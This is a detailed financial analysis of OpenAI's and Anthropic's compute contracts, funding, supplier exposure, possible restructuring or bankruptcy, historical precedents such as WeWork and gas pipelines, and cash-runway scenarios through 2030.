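The six are also borrowing much more. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones report, gives the Bank of England's estimate that their AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion. That is about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with investment-grade ratings, the kind that pension funds and insurers buy. Reuters reported that the Bank also thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI producing the expected profits.

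A lab's trouble could spread through the bond market. If OpenAI asked Oracle for easier terms, bond investors would wonder whether Oracle could collect on its other AI contracts, and they would charge it more to borrow. They might then have the same doubts about Amazon and Microsoft. Those two could absorb higher interest costs much more easily than Oracle because they have large profits from other businesses, but they might be less willing to put new money into a lab.

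The Bank's warning weakens one of the defenders' arguments, that a mix of investors, lenders and suppliers makes funding safe. A mix protects a company only if some funders keep funding it when others withdraw, and the Bank described a system in which many of them depend on the same expectations. The warning doesn't show that either lab is likely to fail.

### Whether the money would last through a bad market

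| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Raised in the autumn of 2026 | About $117bn | $11bn of a possible $20bn |
| Earlier promises still to come | $10bn from Google and $2.5bn from AMD, with conditions | Possibly $35bn from Amazon, with conditions |
| Bank credit line | $15bn | About $4.7bn in March |
| Supplier credit | Up to $42bn from Broadcom for rent; Amazon's facility until May 2029 | No public figure |
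| Next chance to raise a large sum | Sell more shares at the market price | Listing in the first half of 2027 |

Both companies faced a weaker market in the autumn. OpenAI cut its valuation target by 11% and its fundraising target by a third. Anthropic's offer price valued it at about a quarter less than the $2 trillion people had first expected, although its sales were accelerating again in October. Its own results can't easily explain the lower valuation, so investors' general mood about AI probably played a part. But the $2 trillion was only an expectation, and bankers often price a first offering low to make sure it sells.

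Investors distinguished between the two companies. In the same few weeks, Anthropic raised more than ten times as much as OpenAI had secured. Some potential buyers of OpenAI shares may have preferred Anthropic's because they could sell those shares on the stock market the next day.

The two companies share many backers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. SoftBank took out a $40 billion bridge loan in March, mainly to pay for its OpenAI shares, so a fall in OpenAI's value would make it harder for SoftBank to repay the loan and invest again. The labs may soon share lenders as well. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend their first financing vehicle to start a programme of more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for several AI companies, including both labs, by the end of 2028. If lenders lost money on chips leased to OpenAI, they would probably charge Anthropic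 more for its next lease.

Anthropic's largest backers have strong reasons to help it. Zinner puts Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, worth around $200 billion each at the offer price. Amazon's stake is worth nearly twice the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it, so Amazon could lose more from Anthropic's failure than from giving it easier terms. This incentive weakens as Anthropic's share price falls. At a tenth of the offer price, Amazon's stake would be worth about $20 billion, and the spending contract would be its main reason to keep Anthropic in business.

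Anthropic raised its money before it needed it, and its investors can't ask for it back if growth slows, so in a bad market it could wait before selling more shares. OpenAI would still have to raise more than half of the $278 billion it projected burning by the end of 2030, even if every investor in the March round paid in full. If AI shares fell sharply in early 2027, OpenAI would have to choose between going public at a low price and asking for more from Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, whose own shareholders would be questioning what those companies had already spent.

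## What would happen if a company could not pay

If OpenAI couldn't sell shares at a price its owners would accept, or if Anthropic's sales fell far short of its bills, the company would first try to reduce its spending commitments rather than go straight to bankruptcy court. Nearly every way to reduce them requires a supplier's agreement.

### The steps before bankruptcy

The simplest step is to use fewer chips, but that saves money only until usage falls to the contract minimums. To save more, the company has to find someone else to use the idle capacity, either by subletting it, if the contract allows, or by asking the supplier to rent it out.

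The company can also ask for later delivery, which would postpone its payments because they start only when the capacity arrives. A year's delay costs a supplier little if it hasn't ordered the chips yet, but a lot if it has already bought them. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, as Epoch AI estimates, about $7.7 billion of new chips could do the same work as $10 billion of chips that had sat unused for a year.

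A supplier whose capacity is already running might agree to spread out the payments. The hypothetical lab that owes $3 billion a year until the end of 2031 has $9 billion left to pay at the end of 2028. If the supplier accepted $1.8 billion a year for five years instead, the lab's annual bill would fall by 40%, and the supplier would still collect $9 billion. At an 8% interest rate, the new schedule would be worth about 7% less to the supplier than the original one. The supplier would also depend on the lab for two more years while its chips aged.

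A company could also sell itself whole, but the buyer would take over its contracts. A buyer of OpenAI would have to pay for the shares and take on roughly $700 billion of future payments. Few companies could afford that, and competition authorities might object to the ones that could. Microsoft could treat its own $250 billion contract with OpenAI as internal, but it would still have to pay Oracle. Elon Musk sold his AI lab, xAI, more easily in February 2026 because he also ran the buyer, SpaceX.

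### What suppliers have accepted so far

OpenAI has dropped or paused several projects, and both companies have changed the terms of others.

| Date | Deal | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | OpenAI and Oracle's 800-megawatt expansion in Abilene, Texas | They cancelled it |
| March 2026 | Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI | Nvidia invested $30bn in a funding round instead |
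| April 2026 | OpenAI's data centre in Norway | OpenAI backed out of the lease deal |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's data-centre project in the UK | OpenAI paused it six months after announcing it |
| By October 2026 | Anthropic's SpaceX agreements | The monthly price rose from $1.25bn to about $3.1bn, and the earliest exit moved from November 2026 to April and May 2027 |
| November 2026 | About 50,000 chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceX | Anthropic reportedly won't renew the lease |

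The Abilene expansion would have increased OpenAI's total data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 by about 42%. It would have cost about $38 billion at the $47 billion per gigawatt that Sam Altman's construction plan implied. Bisnow reports that OpenAI and Oracle blamed financing problems and changes to OpenAI's demand forecast for the expansion not going ahead.

This is good evidence that suppliers will let OpenAI out of a project they have not yet built, but much weaker evidence about capacity already running. None of the known cancellations involved a supplier accepting less money for chips it had delivered. The cancellations also happened in the spring of 2026, when rents were rising and a supplier could expect to find another customer.

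Until November, the known changes to Anthropic's compute commitments raised its minimums and prices. Then its executives told a meeting of bank analysts that the SpaceX arrangement wouldn't continue past the middle of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Musk first replied that SpaceX would be happy to have the computing power back. A few days later he said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting, and wanted much more.

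Anthropic and SpaceX both have an interest in what investors believe. Anthropic had promised investors that it would replace expensive short-term compute, and SpaceX wants to appear to have other customers waiting to rent its capacity. Anthropic has a contractual right to leave, so its departure wouldn't show that SpaceX was willing to make concessions.

### Whether a lab could resell its spare capacity

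A lab can resell chips only if another company is short of them, so the price it gets depends on why it has spare chips.

Suppose a lab owes $10 billion a year for compute but needs only 60% of it, leaving $4 billion worth idle. If its customers have moved to a rival, the rival needs more chips, and the lab might recover $3 billion or more by renting out the idle capacity. If demand for AI has fallen everywhere, rents will have fallen too. At half the price the lab pays, the idle capacity would bring in $2 billion, or $1 billion if the lab could rent out only half of it.

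The largest known example of a company renting out chips it couldn't use well comes from a shortage. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its others because of communication delays and mismatched chips. SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic, which was desperate for capacity, as part of a deal worth $1.25 billion a month.

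Chip rents rose steeply in the early autumn and then began to fall. The table compares hourly rental prices for Nvidia's older H200 and for the B200 and B300, which belong to its newer Blackwell generation. The September prices come from the trading platform Ornn, as reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The November prices come from Parekh for the H200 and from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) for the B200 and B300, so the methods may differ slightly.

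| Chip | Early September 2026 | Late November 2026 | Change | Fall from autumn peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $4.56 | $6.53 | +43% | 16% |
| B200 | $6.75 | $9.52 | +41% | About 9% |
| B300 | No figure | $10.85 | | 24% |

The falls reversed only part of the rise. In the last week of November, the B200's price rose 4.7% and the B300's price fell 5.7%, while prices for the older H100 and H200 rose.

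Other evidence points to a weaker market. In late November, the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its rent for small groups of Blackwell chips by up to 35%, from $15 to $15.50 an hour down to $10 to $12, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). SpaceX is also offering new tenants the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up, at about $5 an hour starting in early 2027. Parekh points out that this is 23% below the market rate, though still above what an H200 cost in September.

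The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" after years in which sellers assumed that demand had no limit. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say that some AI start-ups committed to more servers than they need and are quietly trying to rent out the excess. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of these start-ups, a well-known company earning tens of millions of dollars a month, sells time on chips that would otherwise sit idle between training runs.

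Musk disputes that the market is weak. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he said that prices were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some larger, tightly connected clusters. He is selling capacity of both kinds. If he is right, a lab could get a better price per chip for a whole training cluster than for smaller groups of chips, but only a handful of companies would want a whole cluster.

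For a lab trying to sublet its compute, the quantity would be a bigger problem than the current price. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's working supply. The batch that SpaceX is advertising at a discount is about 3% of OpenAI's total. If OpenAI tried to sublet half of its 2025 capacity, it would be offering at least 5% of the world's working AI chips at once, and a much larger share of the chips available to rent.

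New supply will compete with any resale. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, the year OpenAI is due to start paying Oracle. More advanced chips may also go to American data centres because new US rules stop Chinese companies from renting them in South-East Asia.

Older contracts would be easier to resell. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI paid about $1.70 an hour for the equivalent of an H100 in 2025. The market price of an H100 was $3.28 in early September 2026, so OpenAI could have sublet that capacity without a loss even if rents had fallen by nearly half. Anthropic's SpaceX chips cost about $3.10 an hour on the same rough basis, which leaves almost no margin.

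### What Chapter 11 does to a compute contract

A lab that couldn't resell enough compute or negotiate better terms could file for Chapter 11. Creditors would then have to stop collecting their old debts, and suppliers generally couldn't cancel their contracts just because the lab had filed, even if the contracts allowed it. The lab would want to file while it still had some cash, because it would have to pay in full for everything it used after filing.

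The company then chooses, with the judge's approval, which contracts to keep and which to reject. To keep one, it must pay any arrears and show that it can meet the terms. Judges usually approve a rejection that makes business sense for the company. The company must keep or reject each contract whole, so it couldn't keep Oracle's chips and change the price on its own. It would use the threat of rejection to negotiate a lower price.

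Rejection counts as a breach of contract just before the bankruptcy filing, so the supplier can claim damages. In general, these are the remaining payments minus the costs the supplier saves and whatever it can earn by renting the capacity to somebody else. The claim ranks with the company's other unsecured debts, behind secured lenders and the costs of the court case, and the company often pays only part of it.

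Suppose the hypothetical lab files for bankruptcy at the end of 2028, with $9 billion left to pay on its contract, and rejects the contract. The supplier finds new tenants for the remaining three years, and unsecured creditors receive 30 cents on the dollar.

| New rent per year | Rent over three years | Supplier's claim | Payment on the claim | Total recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3bn | $9bn | $0 | $0 | $9.0bn |
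| $2bn | $6bn | $3bn | $0.9bn | $6.9bn |
| $1bn | $3bn | $6bn | $1.8bn | $4.8bn |

Even when rents have fallen by two thirds, the supplier gets back a little over half. Most of that comes from the new tenants.

American law limits what a landlord can claim when a tenant in bankruptcy rejects a lease on a building. The landlord can claim any unpaid past rent, plus roughly the greater of one year's rent and 15% of the remaining rent, up to three years' worth. A developer with a 20-year lease could claim about three years of future rent at most. TeraWulf, Anthropic's future landlord in Kentucky, faces this risk. The limit does not apply to cloud contracts or chip leases.

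A company in Chapter 11 must start paying the full rent on leased equipment, such as chips, 60 days after it files, unless it has rejected the lease. If Anthropic rejected its lease with the Broadcom-backed vehicle, the vehicle would get its chips back and Broadcom would still have to honour its guarantee. Anthropic would also lose its $42 billion credit line from Broadcom if it filed, because a company in Chapter 11 can't force a lender to make a promised loan.

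The suppliers might end up owning the company. OpenAI had no debt in March 2026, so Oracle and Microsoft could become its largest creditors if it rejected their contracts in bankruptcy. Creditors are normally paid before shareholders, and a company with little cash often pays them in new shares. Microsoft and Amazon would then recover some of what they lost on their existing shares through their claims as creditors.

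A buyer could also use the court to acquire the models, the brand and only the contracts it wanted. That would be much cheaper than buying the whole company beforehand, so any bidder would have a reason to wait. But waiting is risky because a lab's most valuable assets are its staff and customers. Researchers whose shares had become worthless could leave within days, and many customers pay by usage and could leave within a few weeks.

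### Gas pipelines in the 1980s

The closest precedents for today's compute contracts are the long contracts that American gas pipelines signed after shortages in the 1970s. These obliged the pipelines to take, or pay for, most of the gas that producers could deliver, in many cases at high prices. US gas consumption then fell from 20 trillion cubic feet in 1979 to 16 trillion in 1986, as high prices drove customers to other fuels.

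By the mid-1980s, gas producers' unpaid claims against pipelines had reached roughly $10 billion. The pipelines disputed the claims, renegotiated contracts and paid to end others, typically settling for 10 to 20 cents per dollar claimed, by most estimates. In 1987 the federal regulator allowed a pipeline that absorbed between a quarter and half of its settlement costs to pass the rest on to customers. Some pipelines still failed. Columbia Gas filed for Chapter 11 in 1991, rejected thousands of gas contracts and remained in bankruptcy until 1995.

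The buyers had signed during a shortage, as buyers of compute did in 2025 and 2026, and they got into trouble when demand fell moderately. The producers' willingness to settle is also good evidence that a take-or-pay minimum becomes negotiable when the buyer can't afford it.

Compute suppliers probably wouldn't settle for so little, though. A gas producer could sell undelivered gas later, but a compute supplier can't sell unused chip time later, and it has already paid for the chips. The pipelines also had customers who couldn't easily leave, so the regulator could make those customers share the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic can't pass their costs on to customers who have switched to Gemini.

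### WeWork

WeWork leased office buildings for about 15 years at a time and rented out desks and rooms to customers whose commitments averaged about 15 months. WeWork reported in its 2019 prospectus that it owed $47.2 billion in future lease payments and had $4.0 billion in revenue that customers had committed to. Investors had valued the company at $47 billion that January, but they balked at the prospectus, and WeWork withdrew its IPO.

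WeWork survived for four more years. SoftBank put in billions of dollars more, and WeWork amended or left hundreds of leases while the pandemic emptied its buildings. It filed for Chapter 11 in November 2023 and came out in June 2024. In bankruptcy, it left about 170 locations, cut its future rent by about $12 billion (more than half), and removed over $4 billion of debt. Its shareholders lost their investment.

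By one measure, Anthropic is more exposed than WeWork was. WeWork's signed customer business was worth about 8% of its future lease payments, compared with about 1.5% of Anthropic's commitments at the end of September. The two companies' commitments were similar relative to annual sales, at about 15 times for WeWork and 13 times for Anthropic.

The costs were very different. WeWork spent about $1.93 for each dollar of revenue in 2018, while Anthropic spent $1.03 in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's $2.35 is worse than WeWork's figure, although its revenue is growing and people can't easily get ChatGPT's equivalent by renting a cheaper desk elsewhere. (They can get it from Google, which may be the same problem.)

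Restructuring would also be harder for a lab than it was for WeWork. WeWork had hundreds of landlords, so it could give up bad buildings one at a time and keep the good ones. OpenAI owes most of its money to a few suppliers. Rejecting Oracle's contract would remove a large part of OpenAI's planned capacity at once, which would give Oracle leverage in a renegotiation.

### The telecom network builders

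In the late 1990s companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Global Crossing, which built an undersea network, filed for Chapter 11 in January 2002 with about $12.4 billion of debt and assets recorded in its accounts at about $22 billion. Investors later agreed to buy 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million, which valued the whole company at about $400 million.

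Winstar, a phone company that had bought equipment on credit from Lucent, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million. Another phone company bought most of Winstar's business that December for about $42 million. Years later, a court ordered Lucent to return $188 million that Winstar had paid it before the filing. Bankruptcy law lets a court recover some payments made in the 90 days before a filing, or in the year before if the creditor is an insider. The judges found that Lucent had enough influence over Winstar to count as an insider.

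That ruling matters for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which sell compute to labs they partly own. If a court decided that one of these companies had used its influence over a lab to get paid first, the company might have to return the money. Owning shares in the lab isn't enough on its own to require this.

The telecoms comparison best fits companies that build data centres on borrowed money, such as the neoclouds. Their lenders have little to seize except the equipment, whose price would fall in the same slump. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the phone companies that rented the cables, some of which gained when rents collapsed. But a lab that had agreed to pay fixed prices for compute for years would have to get out of its contracts to benefit.

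Much of the fibre also lay unused for years after the crash, while in 2026 labs have been limiting what customers can do because they don't have enough chips. Fibre lasts for decades, so the buyers of bankrupt networks still had something useful when traffic caught up, but a chip bought in 2027 will be far behind newer ones by 2032. At the panel that The Information published as sponsored content, CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said older chips such as the A100 were still earning strong returns. They do still have customers, but the chip shortage has helped.

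### Who would bear the loss

Shareholders in the failed lab would lose money first. Losses would then fall on its suppliers, the companies that guaranteed its payments, and the lenders that financed the data centres.

| Who | Exposure | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | OpenAI's $300bn contract, and $248bn of its own data-centre leases | Other tenants, if it can find them |
| Microsoft | About $280bn of signed business with OpenAI | Large profits from other products |
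| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4bn from OpenAI and a reported $6.8bn from Anthropic | Take-or-pay terms, which are only as good as the customer |
| SpaceX | Anthropic provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue | 90 days' notice, and its own AI work |
| Broadcom | Up to $71bn of promises for Anthropic's first chip vehicle and rent | The chips |
| Lenders without a guarantee | $4.5bn in the same vehicle | The chips, after other lenders |

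Oracle has the most to lose if OpenAI cannot pay, because it has to spend much of the money before OpenAI pays and its profits are small relative to the contract. The contract averages $60 billion a year, while Oracle's net income in the 2025 financial year was about $12 billion. If OpenAI paid 20% less, the shortfall would be about as large as that entire profit, so Oracle could absorb only a small concession.

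SpaceX's dependence on Anthropic is more recent. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had overtaken the US government as SpaceX's largest customer. SpaceX's other revenue was about $9.5 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic will pay roughly that much each quarter at the full rate. Almost half of SpaceX's sales would then depend on a customer that can leave in the spring.

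The H200s will be a small test of SpaceX's claim, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, that it could easily redeploy the capacity. If all of them were rented at $5 an hour each, they would bring in about $2.2 billion a year, about 6% of what Anthropic is due to pay. Google already pays SpaceX $920 million a month and, according to Musk, wants to rent more.

The neoclouds have less room for error. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* covers investors' worries about their debt and the question of how many of them the market and Nvidia can support. Musk predicted in October that more than 200 of them would go through "guppy-level death and consolidation". Musk competes with them, but Nebius took the risk seriously enough to get its own guarantee. Its chief revenue officer, Marc Boroditsky, said at The Information's panel that Meta had promised to buy any chips Nebius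 couldn't sell.

Investors' reaction to OpenAI's missed targets in April 2026 gives some idea of how they rank these risks. Oracle's and CoreWeave's shares fell more than 7% on the news, while those of Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Arm fell between 2% and 6%, according to The Next Web. CoreWeave's lenders lost much less than its shareholders, as a note it issued that month fell to a record low of 98.63 cents on the dollar, according to Bisnow, which also reports falls in bonds linked to Oracle and to the data-centre company Edged Compute.

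A fall of that size adds only about a third of a percentage point to the yearly return on a five-year note, so lenders expected a slightly higher risk of default and shareholders expected lower profits. The market's reaction to missed targets is also a poor guide to how it would react to a missed payment. On 24 November, the day the SemiAnalysis report came out, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius each fell 11%. Nvidia fell nearly 6% after an earlier rally reversed, so the report was probably only part of the reason.

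### Whether the government would step in

At a conference in November 2025, Sarah Friar raised the idea of federal loan guarantees, which would have made taxpayers liable if OpenAI couldn't pay. She called them a "backstop", but wrote later that day that the word had muddied her point and that OpenAI wasn't seeking one.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major companies building leading models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman made a similar point in the post in which he denied wanting guarantees, writing that if OpenAI got things wrong and couldn't fix them, it should fail, and other companies would continue serving customers.

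OpenAI had still asked for other government help. In a letter to the White House on 27 October 2025, it proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers, and suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. Altman could fairly say that these measures weren't a guarantee of OpenAI's own debts, but they would lower the cost of building, and money for suppliers would also help OpenAI as their customer.

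Sacks's argument is strong for a single failure. If OpenAI closed, its customers could move to Claude or Gemini, and its chips would still work. The argument is much weaker if the trouble spreads, as the Bank of England warned it could. A default by either lab could leave Oracle or several neoclouds short of money while banks still held loans to them. A government that let a lab fail might still lend to the companies around it to keep credit markets working.

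The US government might also want to keep the technology in American hands. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, worth $8.9 billion, so it has shown that it will put money into a struggling company it considers strategic. That sum would cover about two months of OpenAI's cash burn in 2026. A rescue that paid the compute contracts in full would need many times more and would mostly benefit Oracle and Microsoft, which would be hard for any politician to defend.

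The government could also combine public money with bankruptcy, as it did with General Motors in 2009. GM filed for Chapter 11 on 1 June, and a new government-funded company bought its good assets 40 days later. The factories stayed open and most suppliers got paid. The old shareholders lost nearly everything, and investors who held $27 billion of GM's bonds had to accept a minority stake in the new company.

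## What slower growth would do to each company's cash

How close OpenAI or Anthropic might come to needing a rescue depends on how long its money would last if sales disappointed. The basic sum is short:

closing cash = opening cash + revenue − committed compute − other cash costs + new funding

Suppose a lab starts the year with $30 billion in the bank. It earns $20 billion, pays $22 billion for compute and spends $10 billion on everything else. It burns $12 billion, so unless it raises money, it ends the year with $18 billion. Its runway, which is its cash divided by its yearly burn, falls from two and a half years to one and a half.

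Runway is a rough guide because it is calculated at a constant burn rate. If the lab's sales stayed flat and its compute bill rose to $32 billion in the second year, it would burn $22 billion a year, and the remaining $18 billion would last about ten months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills both rise like this.

The scenarios below show how much cash each company would have left if its sales followed a certain path. They are not forecasts of which path sales will take.

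### What each company has in the bank

On 30 September 2026 Anthropic had $95.6 billion of cash and $36.3 billion of short-term investments, a total of $131.9 billion, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026). The rest of the $146.6 billion that Nolan reported is an unused credit line, which the scenarios leave out because Anthropic would have to repay anything it borrowed. Williams writes that even in June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks with more cash than Anthropic.

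Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of the year, including about $2.7 billion in the third quarter. The third-quarter figure is close to its adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, so its adjusted costs, which exclude share-based pay and donation charges, are a reasonable approximation of its cash costs.

OpenAI doesn't publish its cash balance. The Chinese news agency Cailianshe reported on 2 December that OpenAI had more than $100 billion at the end of September, according to a Sina Finance article that the site labels as AI-generated. The figure therefore needs checking against other evidence.

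The $100 billion figure for OpenAI's cash looks a little high. If Amazon hadn't made its second payment, OpenAI could have received at most $77 billion of its March funding round by the end of September. It had probably burned about $31 billion since January, so it would have needed more than $50 billion at the start of the year to have $100 billion left. That is possible, but the figure may also include unused credit or money from Amazon. The OpenAI scenarios start with $100 billion in cash, then with $75 billion.

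### Anthropic over the next 12 months

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from 30 September 2026. Its other cash costs are harder to estimate. They were $5.8 billion, or 36% of revenue, in the first half of the year, and about a third of revenue in the second quarter. The table uses a third. Some of these costs, such as the fees that cloud marketplaces keep, rise and fall with sales.

| | Sales flat | Sales grow 10% a quarter | Sales grow 20% a quarter |
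|---|---|---|---|
| Cash on 30 September 2026 | $131.9bn | $131.9bn | $131.9bn |
| Revenue over 12 months | +$67.8bn | +$86.6bn | +$109.2bn |
| Committed compute | −$70.7bn | −$70.7bn | −$70.7bn |
| Other cash costs | −$22.6bn | −$28.9bn | −$36.4bn |
| Cash from operations | −$25.5bn | −$13.0bn | +$2.1bn |
| Money from the flotation | +$117bn | +$117bn | +$117bn |
| Cash on 30 September 2027 | $223bn | $236bn | $251bn |

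If sales stayed flat, Anthropic's revenue wouldn't cover its compute bill. The company would burn about $25 billion over the year but still end it with far more cash than it started with, because of the money raised in its IPO. Without that money, it would end the year with about $106 billion.

Sales have already passed the flat scenario, which assumes they stay at the third-quarter pace of $67.8 billion a year. The run rate was about $81 billion by the end of October.

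A slump wouldn't use up Anthropic's cash within a year either. If sales fell by 20% every quarter, the company would take in about $40 billion over the 12 months. Even if its other costs stayed at $22.6 billion, it would have about $196 billion left. But its sales would have fallen by nearly 60%, just before the much larger bills of 2028.

Over this first year, the money from the flotation affects Anthropic's cash more than growth does. The difference between flat sales and 20% quarterly growth is about $28 billion, less than a quarter of what the company raised.

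### Anthropic from late 2027 to 2030

On the schedule EconoTimes reports, Anthropic owes an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. How much revenue it needs to meet these payments depends on what share of that revenue it spends on compute.

| Share of revenue spent on compute | Yearly revenue needed | Compared with October's run rate | Left over if other costs take a third |
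|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $234bn | 2.9 times | $39bn a year |
| 60% | $195bn | 2.4 times | $13bn a year |
| 70% | $167bn | 2.1 times | −$6bn a year |

If other costs take a third of revenue, Anthropic loses cash once compute takes more than two thirds. Its break-even revenue is then about $176 billion a year. Sales would have to grow roughly 35% a year from October's level to average that much over the period. This fits Williams's judgement that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup what it has agreed to spend.

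Anthropic can also use its savings to pay the bills, though, so paying them is easier than recouping the money. The next table assumes that sales stay flat from October 2026 until the end of 2030, that Anthropic spreads the later payments evenly and that it raises no more money.

| Yearly sales, with no growth | Cash on 30 September 2027 | Cash at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $40bn, half of October's run rate | $205bn | None; it runs out around the start of 2030 |
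| $68bn, the third-quarter pace | $223bn | None; it runs out in late 2030 |
| $81bn, October's run rate | $232bn | $27bn |
| $100bn | $245bn | $81bn |

Anthropic could therefore stop growing at October's level and still meet its signed commitments for more than four years. This is much better than the critics' argument suggests, mostly because the company raised so much money before the big bills came.

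Anthropic would reach 2031 with $27 billion in cash and another $449 billion of commitments still to pay, many of them due in the early 2030s. It would also be paying for far more compute than it needed. Compute cost 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, it would spend about $45 billion a year on sales of that size, but its commitments from late 2027 average $117 billion a year. Staff, customers and lenders would see the cash shrinking, and some would leave before it ran out.

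Sales of about $72 billion a year would be just enough to make the cash last until the end of 2030, though that threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Yearly sales needed to last until the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| No change | $72bn |
| Other costs take 40% of revenue instead of a third | $79bn |
| Anthropic also pays $150bn for compute without a fixed price, spread over 2028 to 2031 | $111bn |
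| Anthropic had not raised $117bn by going public | $113bn |
| Anthropic leaves SpaceX at the end of May 2027 and saves $88bn | $40bn |

The third row covers payments that Anthropic expects to make but hasn't included in its total. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic estimated in its amended filing that compute deals without fixed dollar amounts could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion as suppliers deliver the capacity. If $150 billion were spread evenly over the four years from 2028, about $112 billion would be due by the end of 2030, and October's sales would no longer be enough.

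Future contracts therefore matter more to Anthropic than almost anything else in the table. Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has ordered. Anthropic may be able to afford the extra contracts if it signs them only when sales are growing, but signing in 2027 for capacity it will need in 2029 would again mean betting on sales it hasn't made.

Leaving the SpaceX contract would have the opposite effect. Anthropic could then pay its remaining bills with about half of October's sales, assuming the commitment total includes the whole contract. But leaving only makes sense if Anthropic no longer needs the chips, so the exit protects it against weak demand. It wouldn't help if Anthropic still had customers but earned too little from each.

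### OpenAI in 2027

OpenAI's cash forecasts have changed several times. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) covers the latest one and reported that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 is a burn of $40 billion.

OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Sina Finance article. That leaves about $41 billion for the other three quarters, or nearly $14 billion each. OpenAI is therefore already burning cash at about $55 billion a year. To meet its 2027 forecast, it would have to cut that rate by more than 25% in the same year its payments to Oracle are due to start.

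The forecast depends on sales. Dina puts OpenAI's forecast revenue for 2027 at about $105 billion. With the $40 billion burn, OpenAI expects to pay out about $145 billion that year. Spending per dollar of revenue would fall from about $2.60 in 2025 to $2.30 in 2026 and $1.38 in 2027, though the 2025 figure includes some non-cash costs.

OpenAI would start 2027 with about $107 billion if it had $100 billion at the end of September, received SoftBank's $10 billion in October and $11 billion from new investors in November, and burned $14 billion in the fourth quarter. The table shows how much would be left at the end of 2027 with no further funding, both if OpenAI still pays out the full $145 billion and if it saves 30 cents for every dollar that revenue falls short.

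| Revenue in 2027 | Monthly sales growth this requires | Burn with no savings | Cash left | Burn with 30 cents saved | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $105bn | About 11% | $40bn | $67bn | $40bn | $67bn |
| $70bn | About 5% | $75bn | $32bn | $64.5bn | $42.5bn |
| $50bn | None | $95bn | $12bn | $78.5bn | $28.5bn |

In the middle row, OpenAI's revenue of $70 billion would still be twice what it expects for 2026. But unless it cut costs, its cash burn would be almost twice the forecast, and its runway at the start of the year would be 17 months instead of 32.

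In the bottom row, sales stay at their end-of-November level throughout 2027. OpenAI would end the year with $12 billion, enough for about six more weeks at the same rate. With the savings, the money would last until about May 2028. OpenAI's bill from Oracle is expected to be larger in 2028 than in 2027, so in both cases the money would probably run out sooner.

If OpenAI had only $75 billion in September, it would start 2027 with $82 billion. If sales then stayed flat, it would run out of cash in November 2027 without savings, or finish the year with less than $4 billion with them.

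The 30 cents is a guess and may be too high. In the bottom row it means saving $16.5 billion, more than half of the roughly $30 billion that OpenAI is spending in 2026 on everything except compute. Some of the saving could come from cancelling planned hiring, which is easier than cutting existing staff.

Revenue still affects cash burn far more than savings do. Moving from the top row to the bottom adds $55 billion to the burn without savings and $38.5 billion with them.

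Outside money would lengthen all of these runways. If OpenAI closed its current round and met Amazon's conditions, it would receive up to $44 billion, which would cover less than six months of cash burn in the table's worst case. It also plans to go public in the first half of 2027. The listing might raise much more, but it would come just as investors were learning which of the table's cases applied to OpenAI.

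### OpenAI's forecast to 2030

In July OpenAI projected burning $278 billion from 2026 to the end of 2030, down from the $305 billion it projected in May, as Stan notes. The projected burn fell even though planned spending on compute rose, because partners are financing much of the construction. Their borrowing doesn't count in OpenAI's cash flow, though OpenAI will pay for it later through its bills.

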